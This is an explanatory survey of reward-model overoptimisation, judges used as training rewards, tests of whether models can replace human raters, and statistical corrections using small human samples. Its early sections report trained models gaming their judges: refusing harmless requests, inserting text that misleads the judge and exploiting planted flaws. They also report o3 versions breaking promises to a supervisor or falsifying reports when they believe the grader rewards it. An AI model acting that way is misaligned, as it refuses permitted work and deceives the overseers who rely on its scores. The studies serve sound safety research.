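Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later experiments. To avoid constant human rating, they treated the scores of a fixed "gold" reward model as the true value of a system's answers. They trained other reward models on the gold model's preferences and optimised language models against them. The score used for training kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones and over-optimised by about the same amount.

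Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far a system's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. When the system picks the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. The gold score at first rises with the square root of the divergence, much as the highest of n normally distributed values rises roughly with the square root of ln n.

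Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. If the true values of answers are normally distributed, the average gain over the original system can be at most

gain = σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The number of comparisons limits the gain because they contain only so much information about which answers are best. More data raises this limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 37%.

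The test of this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score that each reward model could produce. The practical advice is to let K grow no faster than ln(pM), since further optimisation adds risk but little gain.

A gold model's ratings are not human ratings, however. Researchers rarely track human ratings throughout training because human evaluation is expensive and can't supply a numerical score in time, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Most of the experiments below therefore show one model's ratings diverging from another's.

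### Training against model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Each then supplied the rewards for training other language models for up to 1,200 steps.

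The judges that scored immediately agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers, and the largest reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88. But most models trained against these judges ended with perfect or nearly perfect scores from their own judge, after their gold scores had peaked and fallen. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each request raised alpha to 0.90, but the same thing happened.

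With the judges that reasoned first, the gold score kept rising, and rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read 100 answers from a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it consistently declined harmless requests and added text that misled the judge into approving. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't help. On a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. So a rising score from a stronger, separate judge doesn't prove that a system has improved. As with Motif's hallucination cheat, people found the problem by looking at what the system did.

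Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a system is exploiting. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one known bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For instance, an answer that praised itself earned a bonus on top of its ordinary score. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to earn the bonus while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to happen sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared in good answers. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8%. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4%, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1%.

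Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a system would exploit first. They calculated each flaw's exposure:

exposure = how often the system produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the system writes 256 answers at each training step. A flaw that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A flaw that appears in 0.1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.2, so training reinforces the first flaw sooner. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the system first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. In only six of them was this also the flaw that the judge accepted most often.

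Exposure separated exploited flaws from the rest with an AUROC of 0.974. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help (AUROC 0.379), although that comparison involved only four judges. The judges checked maths answers against a reference, which is simpler than predicting human taste. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in the system beforehand, because they appeared in only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original model. In three runs without planted flaws, no exploitation began within 300 steps. A judge with serious weaknesses can therefore be safe for a while if the system never happens to produce answers that exploit them. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

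A separate judge can remain useful for rating the output of a training run. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated how harmful 150 responses from trained models were, without seeing the evaluation judge's scores. The judge agreed with them almost as closely (alpha of 0.786) as they agreed with each other (0.807). But the researchers had chosen responses with a wide range of scores, which makes agreement easier, and the judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did.

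### Learning what the grader rewards

A system may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than any single trick. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

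The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. Changing only the grader's preference would have given ambiguous results, since the model might have inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

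Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Later versions also sided more with the grader on neutral choices of coding style, while preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward widened its average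 gap on a style choice from 33 to 86 points.

These results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that had no safety training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way. The grader in the documents was also an automated code grader, not one used to estimate public opinion. The results are still relevant to using model ratings as rewards. A reward-seeking system would follow the ratings even where they differ from what people want, and its high scores on ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal this.

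### How much the remedies help

Using several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the best-of-100 example with normal errors, averaging nine judges with independent errors would raise the expected value of the chosen item from 1.8 to 2.4. With an error correlation of 0.39, as in the nine-model panel described earlier, it would rise only to 2.1. Averaging also reduces the effect of a large mistake by one judge, but not of a mistake that all nine make. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes as limited the improvements from combining reward models in an earlier study.

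Limiting the optimisation can avoid the worst of the damage. The usual method is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, but this has worked poorly. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given divergence, the penalty raised the score used for training without measurably improving the gold score. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty didn't stop their models from exploiting the judge.

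Stopping early works better if the developer knows when to stop. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the weaker grader, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The grader's own score didn't show this decline. They propose a signal that needs no extra judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely the model is to produce those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer as though it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where three stronger judges gave their highest scores. The signal can't reveal a bad rubric, though. With the better grader, the difference kept shrinking to the end of training, even though the stronger judges preferred the original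 model's answers when they didn't use the rubric.

Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because they cover the new kinds of answer that training has produced. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds in which they collected preference labels on the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised again. Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round, and keeping the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original model was safest, because models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels a developer would need.

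Focusing the effort on the best items also helps. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 improve its rubrics by finding differences between pairs of answers. On medical questions, the trained model beat a stronger version of itself 21.7% of the time with the initial rubrics, 22.4% after one comparison of good answers, and 26.5% after one comparison of excellent answers. Four comparisons of varied excellent answers raised this to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so these figures are circular, but the HealthBench score rose as well, from 30.0% to 35.1%.

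Changing how a reward combines its criteria can remove an incentive to cheat. If the reward is a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training on such a sum made medical answers cover more but left them less appropriate than before training, according to criteria written by physicians. Grouping the criteria and requiring every one in a group to be met made the answers more appropriate without reducing their coverage.

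Blocking one known flaw is less dependable. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one flaw, and in each run the system exploited a different one. Their exposure scores had correctly predicted the new flaw in three of the four runs.

Using human labels to improve the judge is also optimisation and can fail in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

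### Could model ratings define what an AI should aim for?

The most ambitious use of model ratings would be as the goal of a very powerful AI system. Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that GPT-4 had already brought such a use much closer. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

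Barnett separates the problem of specifying a function that gives the value of any outcome from the problem of getting an AI to pursue it. Barnett thinks GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person. It also gave its judgement when asked, which matters because an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett therefore argues that people could use such a model as an adequate "human value function", at least for outcomes described in text. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and accepts that the second problem remains, but concludes that alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is easier than MIRI had suggested.

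Much of the exchange that followed was about what MIRI had believed. Soares replied that the hard part was always getting an AI to act on human values, not to understand them. Yudkowsky's 2024 note on the burning-building story makes a similar point. Barnett agrees that MIRI expected AI to understand human values, but cites its writings as evidence that it also thought specifying them would be hard. For example, Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Whoever is right about MIRI's past views, two disagreements affect whether the ratings could take the place of human judgements.

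The first disagreement is over which values count. Barnett's standard is agreement with the judgements of ordinary people, which is close to an average rating. MIRI's writers often had in mind an idealised standard, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A model that perfectly predicted average opinion in 1800 would have given high ratings to many things that most people now condemn. Barnett treats meeting the idealised standard as something to hope for but not as necessary to avoid disaster. Bensinger partly agreed, saying that an AI could do one limited, useful job and then shut itself down without solving any new problems in moral philosophy.

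The second disagreement, over how much optimisation the function must withstand, is more fundamental. Soares argued that the hard part is finding a target that stays good when a very capable system pursues it, not working out that someone should call for help when a woman in labour has a flat tyre. People's approval of ordinary cases doesn't show that a target will stay good, because such a system could construct an outcome that looks good to people but isn't. Bensinger added that nobody can safely collect training examples of how a superintelligent system should behave in the real world.

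Barnett answered that this standard was too high and that the burning-building story needed only ordinary judgement. Barnett also doubted that a moral, intelligent person with enormous power would destroy the world. Soares replied that people can't directly state a target fit for a superintelligent system, though careful people could reach one indirectly. Relying on a model's picture of human reflection would be riskier, because small flaws in it could lead to very different conclusions.

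GPT-4.5's accuracy on everyday social norms suggests that Barnett's claim about ordinary judgement has held up well. But the essay also says the function can be "optimized safely", which good judgement on ordinary cases doesn't establish. The training experiments support Soares on this point. Liu and colleagues' judges agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers but still became bad optimisation targets within 1,200 training steps, even though the systems being trained were far weaker than the ones Soares had in mind.

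The objection also applies to human raters, who can approve of something that only looks good. It is therefore no reason to prefer human ratings to equally accurate model ratings as the goal of a superintelligent system. The objection is also weaker when there is little optimisation, such as when a model picks the best of 100 plans and people check that plan before acting on it.

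## Testing whether a model can replace human raters

Before relying on a model's ratings, a researcher can have a few people label a sample of the items and compare the model's labels with theirs. The usual measure is accuracy against the majority vote, the share of items on which the model gives the most common human label. This accuracy is hard to interpret on its own because individual people also miss the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that GPT-4o matched the majority on 38% of items when it named the relationship between two words, and on 68% when it chose the better of two chatbot conversations. People also agreed less on the word task, which had 16 possible answers. Two people gave the same answer only 33% of the time, compared with 66% for the conversations. Measured against typical raters, GPT-4o did well enough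 to replace one on the word task but not on the conversations.

Scoring each person against the majority vote doesn't give a fair comparison either, because that person's own vote counts towards it. If three people label items yes or no by tossing coins, each of them matches the majority 75% of the time, while a fourth person tossing a coin matches it only 50%.

A simple alternative is to compare how often the model agrees with a person with how often two people agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, did this for 14 political science classification tasks of 100 texts each. The three researchers and 13 models labelled the texts from the same written instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the researchers much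 less often. The models also disagreed most about the texts that divided the people, and clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement among both models and people. Therefore, when a model's label differs from one person's, the model is not necessarily wrong.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining people. For categories, closeness is the share of the others who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it depends on the squared distances to the others' ratings, so the rating nearer to the others' mean always counts as closer. The invented ratings below show the calculation with Ana left out.

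| Item | Ana | Ben | Cara | Mean of Ben and Cara | Model | Closer to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | Tie |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Model |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | Ana |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | Model |

Ties count for both sides, so the model is at least as close as Ana on 80% of the items, and Ana is at least as close as the model on 60%. With Ben left out, the figures are 80% for the model and 40% for Ben. With Cara left out, both figures are 80%. The model's three figures average 80%. This average is its average advantage probability, which Calderon and colleagues recommend for comparing models.

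Because model labels are cheaper, the model may do slightly worse than the person it replaces. It wins against a person if

model's share > person's share − ε

by more than chance would explain. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. A t-test on the item-by-item differences gives a p-value for each person, and a correction allows for the number of people compared. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

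Five items are too few to conclude anything. If the same pattern held over 100 items, the model would win against Ana and Ben but not Cara using the margin for crowd workers, and two wins out of three is a pass. With the margin for experts, it would beat all three. The margin also matters with real data. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and almost none passed with a margin below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the results.

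The test is suited to cases where the target is an average rating. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gave the mean human rating would never lose to the person left out. Such a model's ratings would have no spread, so passing isn't evidence that a model reproduces the distribution of human ratings. The test also ignores the size of each loss. On item 3, the model gave a 5 where Ben and Cara averaged 2.5, but this counts the same as a narrow loss. A model could therefore pass despite making the rare, very large errors that are most dangerous when a system optimises against its ratings.

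The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. For example, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used three graduate students and sets of 74 and 72 questions. In the original experiments, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on nine of ten datasets, though sometimes only with example ratings in the prompt. Results also varied within a single dataset of skin lesion images, where every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. A researcher who wants ratings of several qualities should test the model on each one separately.

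### Swapping labels and measuring agreement

Another approach is to add the model's labels to a group of human labels and check whether agreement stays as high. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, call their version a Statistical Turing Test. They replaced each person in turn with GPT-4o mini and tested whether the group's Krippendorff's alpha stayed within a margin based on the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

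The model passed on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. It failed on the truthfulness of political statements, although alpha was 0.100 with the model and 0.098 without. The estimates there were too uncertain to rule out a difference larger than the margin, so the failure doesn't show that the model was a bad rater. The group had 43 people, so replacing one of them had little effect, and even random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090.

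Both tests require the same people to label every item. Crowd workers often label only a few items each, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement in a test they published in November 2026. The team includes all three authors of the Alternative Annotator Test. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw items at random from the labelled set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set.
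2. Pick three human labels for each item and calculate alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this 300 times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, alpha falls by less than the margin.

The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so alpha has to stay above 0.56 after the swap. A model that raises alpha can also pass, though it would fail the Statistical Turing Test if the rise was too large. Omar and colleagues argue that such a model may follow the raters' shared view better than a typical person does.

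The researchers checked the test on simulated raters, where they knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. Of the better models, 88% passed with 100 items and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the worse models passed. When the researchers set all the tests to pass the same share of worse models, their test passed more of the better ones than the Alternative Annotator Test or a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test did.

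### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of data, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. Models passed in 71 combinations (35%) with the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination. Some of the extra passes may be due to luck, since each additional prompt is another chance to pass. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another is safer.

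The result depended heavily on the task, as these examples with the default prompt show.

| Dataset | Human alpha | Highest alpha after swapping in a model's labels | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 11 of 11 |
| Flickr8k (photo captions) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0 of 10 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0 of 11 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0 of 11 |

On Flickr8k, the best model narrowly failed. It lowered alpha by about 0.02, and the margin was only 0.013 because people agreed so closely. On Loneliness, people agreed even more closely, but every model's labels were very different from theirs.

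The choice of model also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same number as the much smaller open-weight Gemma 3 12B. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it can replace raters on a given task.

One dataset consisted of photographs with known contents, so answers could be checked for accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

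About 100 items were often sufficient. Models that passed with 300 items needed 115 on average to pass, so a typical test with three labels per item takes roughly 300 to 350 human labels.

### What a pass does not establish

A pass is weak evidence when human raters barely agree, because replacing one of them can then lower alpha only slightly. Three raters make three pairs, and replacing one rater with random labels removes the agreement in two of them, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. An alpha of 0.6 would fall by 0.4, which is ten times the margin, while an alpha of 0.1 would fall by only 0.07, which is within the margin of 0.09. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

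*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) shows how high a model can score under these conditions. In the study, 288 people chose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics, each judging ten pairs from a pool of 50. GPT-5-mini's advantage probability was 84.1%, the share of the time it was at least as close to the other people as the person left out. But two people agreed on only 56% of choices (alpha = 0.118), which implies that a typical person sided with the majority at most about 67% of the time. Since ties count in the model's favour, tossing a coin would have scored about 66%. Ten pairs per person are also too few for the t-test, so the 84.1% is not a formal pass.

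GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 72% of the pairs, so it probably predicted the majority slightly better than one typical person would. But about 58 people judged each pair, and by a rough calculation, the majority of a second group that size would match the first group's on about 85% of the pairs. The model would therefore be a poor replacement for the whole panel.

A model may also pass the test overall but fail for some groups of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew labels from all the raters. When they ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

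Lopsided ratings can distort the result too. In one set of summaries that Calderon and colleagues used, people rated 89% a 5 for factual consistency. The small model Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and passed the test for factual consistency, while stronger models failed. The 11% of summaries with lower scores are the ones a researcher would most want to find, but they had little influence on the result.

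Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied benchmarks made of paired sentences, in which one sentence is meant to be more acceptable than the other. A language model under test gets a pair right if it gives the intended sentence a higher probability. People normally check the pairs first, because speakers don't always agree with the benchmark author about which sentence is better.

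On 348 pairs of English sentences, three current models chose the same sentence as the human majority 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people and 86.9% for a single person. But in 19 of the pairs, at most half of the people chose the intended sentence. The models identified only 9% to 20% of these pairs, while a single person identified 47%. A program that always chose the intended sentence would have identified none of them and still agreed with the majority about 95% of the time. Tang and Qu didn't run either replacement test, but both tests measure overall agreement, so they could also fail to reveal this weakness.

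Language models also tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, so using one model to filter a test raised other models' scores. Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate each sentence separately and flagged a pair if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. They then tested ten small open-weight models on the English pairs and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Among pairs where most people supported the intended sentence, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the flagged ones. Deleting every flagged pair raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. In a repeat with Dutch sentences, the accuracy gap was 13.4 points and the extra rise in scores was 1.6 points.

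The likely reason is that the checking model and the tested models learned from similar text and so reject some of the same sentences, although the study can't confirm this. This circularity affected the models' scores much more than their ranking. At most two of the 45 pairs of tested models swapped places, so the filtered benchmark could still be used to tell which model was better, but it made all of them look closer to human speakers than they were.

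Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them, and reporting how many of the pairs rejected by people the model also flags. Measuring this takes more labels than an ordinary agreement test because, at the rate in the English benchmark, people would reject only five or six pairs in a random sample of 100.

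## Correcting the ratings with a small human sample

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's 10,000 answers people would approve of, and can pay for 200 human labels. If people approve of about half the answers, the labels alone give an estimate with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A language model can rate all 10,000 answers, but its average may be wrong by an unknown amount. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same dilemma. Several methods combine the human labels with the model's ratings. They can use a model that would fail a replacement test, because its ratings only need to carry some information about the human ones.

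### Correcting for known error rates

Let θ be the share of answers that people approve. The model approves a share q₁ of those answers and correctly rejects a share q₀ of the rest. Its total share of approvals, p, is therefore

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. If the model approves 62% of the answers, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, then θ = (0.62 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.6 ≈ 0.53. The raw figure is 9 points too high because the model accepts 30% of the answers that people reject. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high whenever the true share is below 75% and too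 low when it is above.

In practice, the company has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from its 200 labelled answers, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error in those estimates. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the company would have done better to use the labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is worthwhile. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, both have to be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where people approve half the items. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven models they tested met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

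### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate formula uses the labels only to measure the model's mistakes and ignores how many of the labelled answers people approved. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that uses both, and that works for any numerical rating. It starts from a simple identity:

average human rating = average model rating + average of (human rating − model rating)

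The company can calculate the first term on the right from all 10,000 answers and estimate the second from the 200 labelled ones. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 5 and the model's average over all 10,000 answers is 3.8. On the labelled answers, the average human rating is 3.4 and the model's is 3.7, a difference of −0.3. The corrected estimate is 3.8 − 0.3 = 3.5.

The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, but a bad model can make it noisier than the labels alone. A later version, called PPI++, therefore gives the model's ratings a weight, λ:

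estimate = human average on labelled items + λ × (model average on all items − model average on labelled items)

In the example, the model rates the labelled answers 0.1 lower than answers in general, which suggests the sample is slightly worse than average. Setting λ = 1 raises the human average by the full 0.1, from 3.4 to 3.5, while λ = 0 gives the model no influence and leaves the average at 3.4.

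If there are so many model ratings that their sampling error is negligible, the variance of the estimate is

(s² − 2λrsm + λ²m²) / n

where n is the number of labels, s and m are the standard deviations of the human and model ratings, and r is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = rs/m, where it equals (1 − r²)s²/n. Labels alone would give s²/n, so n labels do the work of

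n / (1 − r²)

| Correlation between human and model ratings | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

A model that rates every item exactly one point too high has a correlation of 1, so it is as useful here as a perfect model. Each label can come from one person picked at random from the target population, because personal differences average out across items, although they lower the correlation.

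In the yes/no example, r is 0.62, and the methods compare as follows.

| Method, with 200 randomly chosen labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 8.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 5.4 points |

### Why a judge often can't do better than halve the labels

Developers often use an existing model to judge a newer one that may be better than it is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that in this situation no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many model ratings are available. The proof covers yes/no scores, with labelled items drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the judge matches the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated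 model is right.

The judge's ratings can at most double the effective number of human labels, because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the evaluated model. Suppose the new model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. At best, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones. Half of its flags are then false alarms, but we would need human labels to know that. Here r² is 0.44, so 200 labels combined with the judge's ratings give an estimate as precise as 360 labels alone. As the evaluated model improves, the best possible r² rises towards 0.5 but never exceeds it, so the multiplier 1 / (1 − r²) never exceeds 2.

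The ceiling rises if the judge is better than the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as that model could reduce the labels needed to a quarter. A judge can be better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, strong judges more than doubled the value of the labels only when they evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On chatbot answers, GPT-4 came close to doubling it but never did. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the evaluated model.

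The limit doesn't apply to the company's chatbot, because the model agrees with people on 81% of the chatbot's answers, and people approve only 53% of them. Even so, adding the model's ratings makes each human label worth only 1.6 labels used alone. If people approve half the items, a model must agree with them more than 85% of the time on both approved and rejected items to make each label worth more than two.

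High agreement doesn't guarantee that a model's ratings will reduce the number of human labels needed. If people approve 90% of items and a model approves a random 90%, they will agree on 82% of items and have the same average. But the correlation r between their ratings is 0, so the model's ratings save no human labels.

### How few labels are enough?

The formula n / (1 − r²) assumes that the researcher knows the best λ, but in practice the researcher has to estimate it from the same labels. With few labels, a poor choice of λ can add more error than the model's ratings remove. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed ratings, the method beats labels alone only if r is greater than 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.28 for 15 labels and 0.19 for 30. Using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the estimate also tends to make the confidence interval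 too narrow. The remedy is to split the labels in half, use each half to choose λ for the other, and average the two results. This raises the threshold for 30 labels to 0.28.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, turns a large set of simulations into practical advice:

- Label at least 30 items for each system or condition, and never fewer than 15.
- Choose the items at random.
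- Adjust the model's prompt on separate items, as with the replacement tests.
- Aim for an r² of at least 0.4, which made each label worth about 1.6 on average. Below 0.2, use the human labels alone.

Arawjo also recommends correcting the ratings even when the model agrees closely with people. In simulations of five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected model ratings were most likely to give a false positive when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as "almost perfect". This is probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real effect when there is little noise to obscure it.

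In an example with invented data, a developer tests whether new style rules improve written feedback on 60 practice interviews. The true gain is 1.5 points out of 25, but the rules make the feedback shorter and the judge rates longer text higher. The judge's ratings agree closely with human ones (0.83), yet they show a change of −0.08 points, which could lead the developer to conclude that the rules don't help. Correcting the ratings with 15 human labels for each version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

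Results on real data are modest but useful. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of the first four results in a shopping search were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings of 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about the same precision as 48 human labels alone would give. The model ratings cost $946, a high price for the equivalent of 18 more human labels. Using model ratings for only 3,000 queries gave almost the same precision and would cost about $47 at the same rate.

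Divekar also used 100 labels, which took experts two hours, to rank three versions of a working search engine. The uncorrected ratings didn't distinguish the versions, because the model overrated all of them by similar amounts. The corrected ratings showed that one version was best, and it raised daily sales by about 4% in a live test.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with another correction, design-based supervised learning, on four sets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the results from a full set of expert labels than a small expert sample alone did. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its performance varied more across datasets.

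### Choosing which items people label

Random sampling uses some human labels on items where the model's rating already makes the human answer almost certain. Adaptive auditing sends people more of the uncertain items. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, first have people label about 30 randomly chosen items, then use the results to predict how much the human label could vary for each new item. The more it could vary, the more likely the item is to be sent to a person for labelling.

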